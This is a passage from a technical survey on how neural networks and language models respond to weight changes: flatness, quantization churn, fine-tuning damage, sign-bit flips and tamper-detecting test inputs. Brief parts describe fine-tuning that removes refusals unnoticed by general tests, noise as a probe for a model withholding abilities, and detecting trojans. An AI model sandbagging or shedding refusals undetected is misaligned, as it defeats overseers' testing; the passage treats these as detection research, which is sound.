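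Harwani also built two networks by hand to show why flatness doesn't separate memorizing from learning. The task is to multiply the first two of d inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. The memorizing network has one hidden unit per training item, which responds only to that item. The network that uses the rule has one hidden unit for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs. In both networks exactly one unit responds to each training item, and the units can be scaled to give both networks the same trace. With ten inputs and a scale of 1, that trace is 12. But the squared length of all the weights is 16 for the network that uses the rule and 92 times the number of training items for the one that memorizes, so weight decay favours the network that uses the rule.

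SAM helped once weight decay was present. With both, networks learned the rule in as little as a quarter of the epochs (passes through the training data). Each SAM step takes about twice the computation, so total computation fell by at most about half.

Harwani's results contradict the idea that flatness alone is enough for generalization, at least on this task. Researchers still dispute whether it is necessary. Han and colleagues (2025) delayed grokking by training networks away from flat solutions, and concluded that generalization requires relative flatness. But they used the simpler bound, and Opazo found that penalizing this bound changes two networks with identical outputs in different ways. Opazo's long runs on CIFAR-10 reproduced a large, reversible loss of generalization, but gave less consistent evidence that such a penalty specifically delays learning after memorization.

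### Whether longer training makes a model more fragile

Someone who plans to compress or fine-tune a model cares more about whether flatness predicts the damage from later weight changes. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pre-training can make a model perform worse after such a change. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, from several points in its pre-training. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pre-training continued. After fine-tuning on instructions, though, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction following than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on science questions. They saw no such reversal in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens.

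The saved versions of OLMo-1B came from a single training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained at lower rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added Gaussian noise to each group of weights, scaled to the group's spread before training. For a given amount of noise, the models with more training always lost more performance. Extra training still improved the noisy models at first, but beyond some point it made them worse, and that point came earlier with more noise.

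Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this sensitivity to the falling learning rate. A lower learning rate η lets training settle in sharper regions of the loss, because the limit on curvature is 2/η. The Hessian of a large model requires too much computation, so they estimated sharpness by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the outputs before and after. This estimate averages over random directions, so it is closer to the Hessian's trace than to its largest eigenvalue, which is how they formally define sharpness. They checked the estimate against the Hessian in a model with 14 million parameters.

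Two of the five models Rofin and colleagues studied, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, were trained at a constant learning rate that was lowered only near the end of the run. Their sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3-3B, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational. It also doesn't fully explain the results from Springer and colleagues' small models, since those all ended at a learning rate of zero. However, their learning rate fell gradually, so longer runs also took more steps at low rates, and training length and learning rate may both contribute.

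The learning rate during fine-tuning also matters. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion parameters and compared runs that reached the same loss on the new data. The runs with higher learning rates had lost more of their general ability.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) shows a similar effect for rounding. With the rest of the training recipe fixed, higher learning rates led to smaller quantization errors. The paper also tests averaging weights from several points in a constant-rate run as an alternative to lowering the rate during training.

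Watts and colleagues tested the connection by training language models of 20 to 150 million parameters with either SAM, to make them flatter, or AdamW, a standard optimizer. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.5 after AdamW but only 0.1 after SAM, when both models reached the same loss on code. SAM also reduced the damage from Gaussian noise and, in the longest runs, cut the damage from 4-bit quantization by a factor of two to three. Higher peak learning rates had similar benefits, even when they made the original model worse.

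They then trained OLMo-2-1B on 50 billion further tokens, either with SAM or with the original recipe. Before any change to the weights, the SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, against 43.2 for the other. The SAM version lost 40% less performance under 4-bit quantization and 31% less after fine-tuning on mathematics. Fine-tuning on music data damaged both about equally.

The second-order formula explained these results only roughly. When Watts and colleagues applied it to each fine-tuned 60-million-parameter model, it usually overestimated the new loss. It was most accurate after short pre-training and gentle fine-tuning. The SAM models had lower curvature in the direction that fine-tuning moved the weights, which supports the explanation even where the predicted losses were wrong.

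### Flat regions in language-model scores

In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured benchmark scores instead of the loss as they moved the weights. They tested the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 on MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and AdvBench (refusing harmful requests). For each model, they drew a random direction, with an independent Gaussian number for each weight, and moved the weights along it in small steps.

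The scores barely changed up to a certain distance and then collapsed. Chen and colleagues call the stable region a basin. In Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at 1.00 up to a noise level of 0.001 per weight. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general knowledge score at 0.76 up to 0.0015. The edge of the basin was less distinct for programming.

| Noise per weight | Programming score |
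|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.89 |
| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.003 | 0.80 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.0045 | 0.54 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.0055 | 0.11 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

If a typical weight in a model of this size is about 0.02, noise of 0.002 is about 10% of that weight, which is close to the typical error from 4-bit rounding.

Larger models had larger basins. In the Qwen2.5 family, the half-billion-parameter model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

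When Chen and colleagues used a likelihood-based measure on Qwen2.5-7B, the flat floor disappeared and performance changed smoothly with distance. Any amount of noise shifts the probabilities, but a score changes only if an answer changes from right to wrong or back. Chen and colleagues think this threshold effect doesn't fully explain the basins, because inside them the models often worded their replies differently and still reached the right answer. Some answers could still turn wrong while as many others turn right at a steady mathematics score of 0.84, but not at the refusal score of 1.00, where there were no wrong answers to become right.

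They also report that basins widened during pre-training, which seems to contradict Springer and colleagues. The difference may lie in how long the models trained. Even in their shortest run, Springer and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter model on more than 130 tokens per parameter, over six times the compute-optimal ratio of about 20. Basins might widen early in training and become more fragile in very long runs, but confirming this would require a single experiment that covers both stages.

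### The worst direction, and fine-tuning in between

Chen and colleagues used gradient steps to search for the worst direction, meaning the change of a fixed length that raised the loss most. In all three models, every score collapsed at the smallest step they plotted. Random noise can have a large total length even when it changes each weight very little. In a model with 7 billion weights, noise of only 0.0005 per weight has a length of about 0.0005 × √(7 billion) ≈ 42. Random noise does less damage than the worst change of the same length because it is spread over billions of directions, most of them harmless, while the worst change is entirely in the most damaging direction.

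Fine-tuning usually falls between these extremes. Chen and colleagues computed how three kinds of fine-tuning changed the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, then scaled each change to the same length as the random noise.

- The model's developers had made an official further-trained version, with data similar to the original. Its direction behaved much like random noise.
- One pass through Alpaca, a set of general instructions unlike the model's earlier data, gave a narrower and sharper valley.
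- Ten steps on harmful requests gave a direction in which the refusal score collapsed quickly while the scores for mathematics, programming and general knowledge held up.

The last result shows that a direction can be nearly the most damaging one for a particular ability but no more damaging than a typical direction for others. A tester who measures only general ability could miss the change.

The width of a basin does give a mathematical guarantee against any change, including the worst one, but the guarantee is very weak. Suppose a model scores p on average when someone adds Gaussian noise of size σ to its weights. After any weight change of length r, the average score under the same noise is at least

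Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, changing just ten weights by 0.001 each lowers the guaranteed score to about 0.59. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more weights than that. The guarantee also applies to the model with noise added, not to the model people normally run.

Adding noise during training widened the basins. Chen and colleagues trained a 127-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to keep its loss low under Gaussian noise, and it degraded less than normally trained models both under noise and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. Noise tolerance can therefore be a useful predictor of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, though it is a poor predictor of the worst case.

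### Two altered sign bits

Computers store each weight as a row of bits, one of which, the sign bit, records whether the number is positive or negative. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) found that changing two chosen sign bits reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning model with about 30 billion parameters, from 78% to 0%. Changing two sign bits also removed 99.8% of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

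Random changes of the same kind were far less harmful. Galil and colleagues tested 48 image classifiers. In many of them, flipping up to 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently lower accuracy. They also found that protecting a small share of the most vulnerable bits makes a model much more resistant to deliberate changes.

Flipping a weight's sign changes the weight by twice its size. Flipping two signs usually moves the weights a tiny distance compared with adding noise to every weight, so neither the number of altered weights nor the distance moved is a safe measure of harm. A robustness test with random noise estimates the risk from errors that resemble random noise, but gives almost no information about changes deliberately chosen to do damage or rare accidental errors in sensitive weights.

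### An average over items

All these measures use a loss averaged over many items. Where that average is at a minimum, its gradient is zero, but the gradients for individual items usually aren't. They cancel because a change that helps some items hurts others.

Opazo shows this with a training set of three items that have the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best a model can do is give label 1 a probability of 2/3, which corresponds to a logit difference of 0.693. Lowering that difference by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.034 on each of the two items labelled 1 and reduces it by 0.066 on the third. The average loss rises by only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the smaller individual change.

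The same thing happens in trained networks. Using five image classifiers and 2,048 test images, Opazo changed the inputs to the last layer by 0.1% in the direction that raised each image's loss fastest. The slope of the individual image's loss typically contributed more than ten times as much to the rise as the curvature term, which was an upper bound.

The average loss also doesn't determine how many answers flip. Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions correctly, each with a probability of 0.90. One weight change lowers all 100 probabilities to 0.88. Another lowers two of them to 0.29 and leaves the rest unchanged. Both changes raise the average loss by about 0.02, but the first flips no answers and the second flips two.

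## What equal accuracy leaves out

Accuracy, like the average loss, is an average over test items, so a weight change that makes some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right can leave it almost the same. A tester has to compare the two versions' answers item by item to find out how many changed.

### Four possible results for each item

Two versions can both answer an item correctly, both answer it wrongly, or split, with only one correct. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of items with each result in a two-by-two table. The table below does the same for two 4-bit copies of the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which Singh tested on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One copy was made with GPTQ and the other with AWQ, two quantization methods that use sample text to decide how to round the weights. The figures are averages over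 five such pairs.

| | AWQ right | AWQ wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ right | 65.16% | 9.12% | 74.28% |
| GPTQ wrong | 8.54% | 17.18% | 25.72% |
| Total | 73.70% | 26.30% | 100% |

One copy solved 74.28% of the problems and the other solved 73.70%, a net difference of 0.58 points. Both copies solved 65.16%, so the first alone solved 9.12% and the second alone solved 8.54%. The net difference is the gap between these two shares, while churn is their sum, 17.66%. About 177 of the 1,000 problems changed between right and wrong, but the total number solved changed by only about six. The two copies gave different answers to 28.7% of the problems, including those where both answers were wrong.

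*Displacement Is Not Direction* writes the relationship as

net accuracy difference = churn × (2f − 1)

where f is the share of changes that are gains. Going from the GPTQ copy to the AWQ copy, f is 48.4%, which gives the loss of 0.58 points. When f is exactly one half, the net difference is zero, however high the churn.

Two accuracies put only loose limits on churn, so it helps to compare the measured churn with the churn expected if the models' errors were unrelated. At the accuracies in the table, the expected churn is 38.5%. The measured churn between the two copies of Qwen2.5-7B was 46% of that, even though they started from the same weights. Statisticians often report one minus this ratio, here 0.54, as Cohen's kappa.

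### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues introduced churn as a measure for compressed language models, calling it "flips". They found that the numbers of correct answers gained and lost were often nearly equal. This is surprising at first, because a model that is right more often than wrong has more correct answers to lose than wrong answers to fix. On a question with four options, a correct answer can also change to any of three wrong ones, while a wrong answer can change to only one correct one.

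Their explanation starts from the score margin, which they measured as the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, Llama 2 70B's gap averaged 0.76 when it answered correctly and 0.43 when it answered incorrectly. Wrong answers therefore changed more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the model's correct answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it becomes right more than one time in three, because the other three options aren't equally likely. Dutta and colleagues counted only changes between right and wrong answers. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have added 43% to their count on MMLU. If as many answers became right as became wrong, about 54% of the wrong answers that changed became right.

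Perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts text, is the exponential of the average loss per token. Higher probabilities for some tokens can therefore cancel lower ones for others, just as new correct answers can cancel new errors when accuracy is calculated.

### Churn in public test records

Singh's survey shows how common this cancellation is. It covers 1,707 pairs, each a compressed model and its original tested on one task, with models of 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. Median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net difference of 2.2 points. Of the 145 pairs with identical accuracy, 128 had some churn. In the most extreme of these, a test on one MMLU subject, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

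Most of the survey covers volunteers' compressed copies of models from 2023. A smaller part covers one company's more recent copies of Llama 3.1.

| Source | Pairs | Median churn | Median net difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' copies of 2023 models | 1,398 | 13.7% | 2.6 points |
| One company's copies of Llama 3.1 | 309 | 4.8% | 0.9 points |

The newer copies changed far fewer items, but the ratio was 5.2 in both groups.

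That ratio depends on the size of the test, so it is not a constant of compression. Suppose each changed item is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. If k items change, the typical net difference is about 0.67 × √k items. With 12% churn on a 100-item test, 12 items change and the typical net difference is 2.3 items, a ratio of about five. With the same churn on a 10,000-item test, 1,200 items change and the typical net difference is 23 items, a ratio of about 51. Many of the tests in the survey were small, so a ratio of five is close to what chance alone would produce.

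Larger tests make it easier to tell a real loss from chance. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) used 31,275 public questions to test compressed copies of two models that choose one option from a fixed list. The table gives their results for the larger model, Clef, which has 27 billion parameters.

| Format | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another | Net change in correct answers |
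|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 4-bit (NVFP4) | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

With the 4-bit Q4_K_M copy, 866 answers changed between right and wrong, for a net loss of six. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a net difference of about 20 would be typical, so these results show no sign of a loss in accuracy. With NVFP4, also a 4-bit copy, 1,322 answers changed, and the typical net difference would be about 25. The actual net loss was 202, which is far larger, so this copy was measurably less accurate.

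### A different sample of text can change the winner

GPTQ and AWQ both rely on sample text, called a calibration sample. Singh drew five calibration samples from the same collection of web text, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, and gave both methods the same five. The experiment covered four models and two benchmarks. In the table, the gap is the difference between the two methods' average accuracies over the five samples. The range is how much accuracy varied between samples, for whichever method varied more.

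| Model | Test | Gap (points) | Range (points) | Winner reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MMLU | 1.2 | 4.1 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 9.7 | 3.3 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 3.1 | 6.4 | no |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 1.8 | 3.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | 0.6 | 1.6 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 4.8 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | 1.7 | 4.0 | yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.3 | 3.3 | yes |

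In five of the eight cases, GPTQ was more accurate with one sample and AWQ with another. In seven, changing the sample changed at least one method's accuracy by more than the difference between the methods. The median churn between the two methods was 12.7 times the net difference. The Qwen2.5-7B result on GSM8K was the most extreme of the eight.

The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K. The GSM8K runs used only 1,000 problems, and in three of the four the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Three of the five reversals came from GSM8K. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the range was 5.5 to 17.5 times the statistical error, so the calibration sample clearly affected accuracy.

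Averaging over the five samples gave a more stable ranking. Singh resampled both the samples and the test items many times, and in six of the eight cases the average ranking reversed in fewer than 5% of repeats. Earlier work had found that the choice of sample text barely affects recent models. Singh points out that the findings are compatible, because a small effect can still exceed the gap between two good methods.

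### Whether the changes matter

A changed answer adds the same amount to churn whether the model was nearly undecided or quite sure. Suppose the original gives the correct answer a probability of 51% and a rival 49%, and the compressed copy reverses these numbers. The item counts as a loss, although the probability of the correct answer fell by only 2 percentage points. If most changes are like this, churn mainly reflects different guesses on questions that neither version can answer reliably.

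Blagojevich and Sunderland found that most of the changes were on questions where the original Clef gave its top answer a probability below 70%. These made up 17.7% of the questions but contained 89% of the changes from Q4_K_M and 79% of those from NVFP4. On the 19,233 questions where Clef gave its top answer a probability of at least 90%, NVFP4 changed 28 answers.

*The Vulnerability Window* explains this pattern by treating rounding as random noise added to the margin. If z is the margin divided by the typical size of the noise, the answer flips with probability Φ(−z), which is 50% at a tie, 16% at z = 1 and 2% at z = 2. In 30 tests of reward models, between 88.9% and 100% of the flips had a z below 2. The formula was less reliable for language models judging other models' replies. In one of six tests, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip, but 37.6% did. Some of these judges'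 decisions flipped at a z between 3 and 5, where random noise should almost never change an answer, so random flips on close calls don't explain all churn.

Asking each question several times can help separate real changes from guesses. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question ten times with random sampling. When each model answered once with greedy decoding, 329 questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the two models, but 25% of these showed no reliable change over the ten samples. The single greedy runs also missed 42% of the questions that did change reliably.

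Both percentages probably understate the role of chance. In this comparison, a question counted as reliably changed if the number of correct answers out of ten changed by two or more. A model that gets a question right half the time would show a difference that large in about half of all repeats, even if its weights hadn't changed. Cacioli shuffled the version labels in a second comparison, between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, and found that chance alone could account for all the apparent losses. Version updates like these also involve much more training than a small weight change does.

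More churn does not necessarily mean lower quality. *Displacement Is Not Direction* measured 28 compressed copies of one model and 41 of another. Across all copies, those with a higher KL divergence from the original tended to have lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither differed reliably from zero. In these closest copies, KL divergence still predicted how many answers changed between right and wrong (correlations of 0.94 and 0.55), but not whether the changes were gains or losses.

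This result is weaker than it looks because the paper set the cutoff for "close to the original" at a point where the correlation was no longer significant. The paper also repeated the analysis with copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and again found no reliable correlation. But copies selected for nearly equal scores leave little variation for KL divergence to predict, and each group had only 16 to 22 copies. The analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship between distance and quality.

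Rounding to 4 bits flipped many more answers than ordinary variation between runs did. Blagojevich and Sunderland restarted the server and changed the software, batch size and kernel, all without quantizing the model any further. Each of these changes flipped at most 22 of 2,400 answers, while rounding to 4 bits flipped between 84 and 139. The milder of the two 8-bit formats flipped 21 to 25, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of a restart.

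Dutta and colleagues also checked whether compression harmed longer replies. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 at 16 bits and between 6.80 and 7.02 in three 4-bit versions. On MMLU, however, the compressed models they examined most closely were within 1% of the original. They also read the replies. When asked to list only books published after 1980, for example, the 4-bit model included some from 1954.

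These results are suggestive, but the models and the judge are several generations old, and the judge's scores were noisy. Two compressed versions of the 13-billion-parameter model scored about 0.3 points higher than the original, a difference about as large as some of the 70-billion-parameter model's losses. However, all six compressed versions of the larger model scored lower than the original, which is harder to attribute to noise. The examples of bad replies came from a set of about 30 that the researchers had picked out for such problems, so they don't show how often compression causes them.

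Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, which may or may not make results worse in use. Accuracy may be enough if the model will do the benchmark's task and only the average result matters. Churn matters more to someone who depends on individual answers, such as a company whose model approves or rejects requests. Even a flip on a near-tie changes the result for the person who made the request.

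Most flips occur on uncertain questions, so such a company can send those questions to the original model. For the smaller of Blagojevich and Sunderland's two models, sending 17–18% of public questions to the original raised agreement to 99.5–99.7%. On their private business data, the share of questions sent was 26–30%.

A change in the scoring rule can also create churn, even if the model stays the same. When Singh changed the rule that extracts the final answer from a reply, one model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, though its replies were identical. A comparison between two versions is therefore meaningful only if both are scored by the same rule.

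### When some kinds of input lose more than others

Suppose 5% of a test's items belong to a rare category, and compression lowers accuracy on that category by 20 points. This lowers overall accuracy by only one point, which a gain of about one point on the other items would cancel. The overall score would be the same, but the model would be much worse for anyone who mainly asks about the rare category.

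According to Khan and Tiwari, Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that compressed image classifiers differed from the originals on a narrow subset of images even when overall accuracy matched. Dutta and colleagues cite further work by the same group that found more bias in compressed image classifiers despite similar accuracy. Proskurina and colleagues later reported a similar pattern in language models, where 4-bit rounding particularly affected examples the original model was already unsure about.

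In a test of matching customers' requests to a list of purposes or recognizing that none fits, Blagojevich and Sunderland found that answers to some requests changed more often than others. In the smaller model, 4-bit rounding flipped 2.0–2.6% of the answers to requests that fitted no purpose, but only 0.2% of the rest. The flips went in both directions, so the model did not become measurably worse at recognizing such requests. With FP8, it recognized 0.66 percentage points fewer of them, while its accuracy on ordinary requests stayed the same. Answers also flipped more often on longer inputs. With 4-bit rounding, the flip rate was about 1.2 percentage points higher in the longest quarter of inputs than in the shortest.

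Khan and Tiwari compared how Laya, a small decision model, handled familiar and unfamiliar questions. Its flip rate on public benchmarks rose sharply after 4-bit rounding, and milder changes had the same effect.

| Change to the model | Flips on familiar questions | Flips on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 instead of 32-bit numbers | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| 6-bit rounding | 1.3% | 5.9% |
| Six layers deleted | 0.9% | 9.1% |

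In all 35 settings tested, the flip rate on unfamiliar questions was at least as high as on familiar ones. But Laya was close to guessing on the unfamiliar questions even before compression, so many of the flips replaced one guess with another. The higher flip rates therefore aren't evidence of a larger loss of accuracy.

Version updates can also make a model more accurate in one subject and less accurate in another. In Cacioli's test, Llama 3.1 improved on Llama 3 in economics, law and psychology but got worse at physics. Qwen 3 improved on Qwen 2.5 in every subject except law. Reporting accuracy separately for each subject reveals losses like these, as long as the tester chose the right categories and each contains enough items.

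### Identical outputs from different internals

If two networks gave the same output for every possible input, they would score the same on every benchmark and the churn between them would be zero. They could still react differently to a change in their weights. The rescaled ReLU networks discussed earlier are one example, but they differ only in the scale of their weights. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes networks that also differ in how they organize the computation.

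Kumar and colleagues used small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. One network, which drew a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors repeatedly picked images they liked and the program bred new ones from the networks that drew them. The researchers then trained a second network with the same layout by gradient descent, the usual method, until it produced practically the same skull.

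Varying one weight at a time over a range of values affected the Picbreeder network and the trained network differently. In the Picbreeder network, some weights controlled a recognizable feature of the picture. One changed the height of the skull's mouth, for instance, and another made the skull appear to wink. Most changes kept the skull symmetric. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the picture without a recognizable pattern and almost always broke the symmetry.

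The values inside the networks suggest a reason. In the Picbreeder network, units in the early layers produced symmetric patterns, and later layers used them for both halves of the face. The trained network built the two halves separately, and its patterns did not become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. "Fractured" means the network computes one concept in several places, and "entangled" means features that should be independent affect one another. They found the same contrast with two other pictures, with ReLU networks, and when they moved many weights together in random directions.

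This experiment shows that identical outputs don't guarantee similar internals, but it provides little evidence about how common the problem is in large models. The networks were tiny, and Picbreeder may have favoured orderly responses to weight changes, which ordinary training doesn't select for. Visitors chose among pictures drawn by slightly altered networks, so a network's descendants were more likely to be chosen if they still drew recognisable pictures.

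For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely on indirect evidence. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. They take this as a sign that the model handled addition differently for different objects. They also argue that larger models may stop making such mistakes while keeping the fractured structure. That is possible, but then correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, so testing it requires looking inside the models or changing their weights.

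If that is right, two versions that agree on every test item could still respond very differently to later fine-tuning. A tester who expects further training could add the same small weight changes to both versions and compare the results.

### Weight noise as a search for hidden abilities

Varying the weights might also reveal abilities that a model doesn't show in ordinary tests. The task experts that Gan and Isola reported among their noisy copies would be one example. If a model had learned to withhold answers it could give, noise might disrupt the withholding before it damaged the knowledge. Gains would then clearly outnumber losses in the two-by-two table.

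But some noisy copies will score higher by luck. Suppose each copy has 18% churn on 1,000 questions, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The net difference then has a standard deviation of about 13 questions, or 1.3 points. The best of 500 independent copies would score about 4 points above the original, even though none had gained ability. To rule this out, a tester has to score the selected copy again on new questions.

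Even an improvement that lasts should be compared with the effect of the random logit biases that Dufour and colleagues used. Noise in the weights may help only by making some tokens more likely, for instance by changing which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The improvement would be evidence of a hidden ability only if the noisy weights did clearly better than the biased logits.

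## Test inputs that react to small weight changes

Most items in an ordinary test set react weakly to a small weight change, because the model's top score is far above its second-highest. A tester who only wants to know whether the weights have changed can choose inputs that react more strongly. This helps people who use a model through an online service, since they can't inspect the weights.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *TamperNN*, calculate how many inputs such a tester needs. Suppose a weight change flips the answer to each input with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of s inputs reveals the change is 1 − (1 − p)ˢ. To make that chance at least 99%, the tester needs

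s ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

| Chance that one input flips | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
| 2% | 228 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 50% | 7 |
| 80% | 3 |

In Le Merrer and Trédan's experiments with handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label after any of the weight changes they tried on three small networks. In two of the networks, testing with 100 ordinary images did not reveal 8-bit rounding.

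### Sensitive samples

In *VerIDeep*, He, Zhang and Lee (2018) constructed inputs for which a small change in the weights changes the output as much as possible. The inputs were meant to let a customer who has uploaded a model to a cloud service check that nobody has compressed it or tampered with it.

If the weights W change by Δw, the ideal input x maximizes ‖f(W + Δw, x) − f(W, x)‖², the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The customer does not know Δw in advance. By the first-order estimate, though, output i moves by about gᵢ·Δw, where gᵢ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. If Δw is random noise with standard deviation σ on every weight, the square of this movement averages σ²‖gᵢ‖². The customer can therefore ignore Δw and look for the input with the longest gradients:

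S(x) = Σᵢ ‖∂fᵢ(W, x)/∂W‖²

S is the sensitivity of the input, and an input that maximizes S is a sensitive sample. A high S does not guarantee that the input will reveal every weight change, because a Δw that is orthogonal to all the gradients leaves the outputs almost unchanged.

The small network worked out by hand shows that a high S can reflect the size of an input rather than how easily its answer flips. With the two logits as outputs and the four hidden-layer weights as W, S is 10 on input (1, 1) and 40 on input (2, 2), because a larger input multiplies the effect of every weight change. S is only 6.25 on the border input (1, 0), although the slightest weight change can flip the answer there.

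If the outputs are probabilities, near-ties raise S, as do large movements. For the weights of the last layer and a choice between two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, S = 4p²(1 − p)²‖h‖², where h is the list of numbers entering the layer. The factor 4p²(1 − p)² is 0.25 at a tie and 0.0004 when p is 0.99.

He and colleagues used the last layer's weights in their experiments and searched as follows:

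1. Start from an ordinary image.
2. Calculate S and how fast it rises with each pixel.
3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises S, and cut off any values outside the permitted range of 0 to 255.
4. Repeat until the image differs from the original by more than a set amount, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

The search requires the original weights. After that, the customer only has to send the images to the service and compare its answers with the stored ones.

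A single image misses some weight changes. If a unit's output is zero, changing the weights that carry its signal onward has no effect, just as changes to unit a had none on input (1, 1). He and colleagues therefore generated 100 candidate images and repeatedly picked the one that switched on the most units not yet covered. In a face recognition network, ten images chosen this way together switched on 3,296 of 4,096 units.

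The table gives the share of trials in which the top label changed for at least one image. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses.

| Change to the network | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 5 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan in a face recognizer | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Retraining to misread stop signs | 87.7% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
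| 8-bit rounding of a photo classifier | 50.3% | 84.7% | 95.2% | 99.1% |

Testing with two ordinary images detected the stop-sign change in only 10.6% of trials. Rounding was the hardest of the three changes to detect, even though it lowered the classifier's accuracy from 87.6% to 84.1%, a larger loss than 8-bit rounding usually causes today.

He et al. reported no false alarms, because their networks always gave the same answer to the same image. Current language model services don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so a near-tie between two possible outputs can flip even when the weights haven't changed.

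### Selection by trial

A simpler method is to add noise to the weights and see which inputs change label. Le Merrer and Trédan recorded a network's labels for 10,000 test images, added a small random number to every weight, and kept the images whose labels changed. They used just enough noise to get slightly more than 100 such images per network. This method also needs the original weights, but no gradients.

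They then checked whether the selected images also changed label after other modifications to the network: 8-bit rounding, setting small weights to zero, retraining on 300 images, and embedding a hidden ownership mark. In the simplest network, half of the selected images changed label after retraining, compared with about 1% of ordinary images. By the formula above, a tester would need 7 selected images or 459 ordinary ones to detect the retraining. Images whose labels flip under random noise can therefore also reveal changes made by training. The method worked less well on a recurrent network, which processes its input in sequence.

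Two other designs did better on average. In one, Le Merrer and Trédan altered test images just enough to cross the boundary between two labels. Up to 86% of these images changed label after a weight change. The other used random grids of black and white pixels, on the theory that training fixes the boundaries only near real images, so they can move elsewhere. Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) later cast doubt on that theory in *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*. Random-noise images never changed label in their digit classifier, whether they retrained it or added noise to its weights.

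Very small changes were not detected. When Le Merrer and Trédan set all weights below 0.004 to zero in the simplest network, accuracy changed by 0.02 percentage points, but none of the 100 selected images changed label. With a threshold of 0.003, they found no test image that changed label. They repeated the comparison on five image classifiers with 4 to 144 million parameters. The selected images changed label up to 15 times as often as ordinary ones, but neither kind revealed the smallest change.

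Yin and colleagues adjusted the pixels of training images step by step until the classifier gave nearly equal probabilities to all the classes. They then added Gaussian noise to the weights and counted how many predicted labels changed.

| Images | Noise per weight | Ordinary test images changed | Adjusted images changed |
|---|---|---|---|
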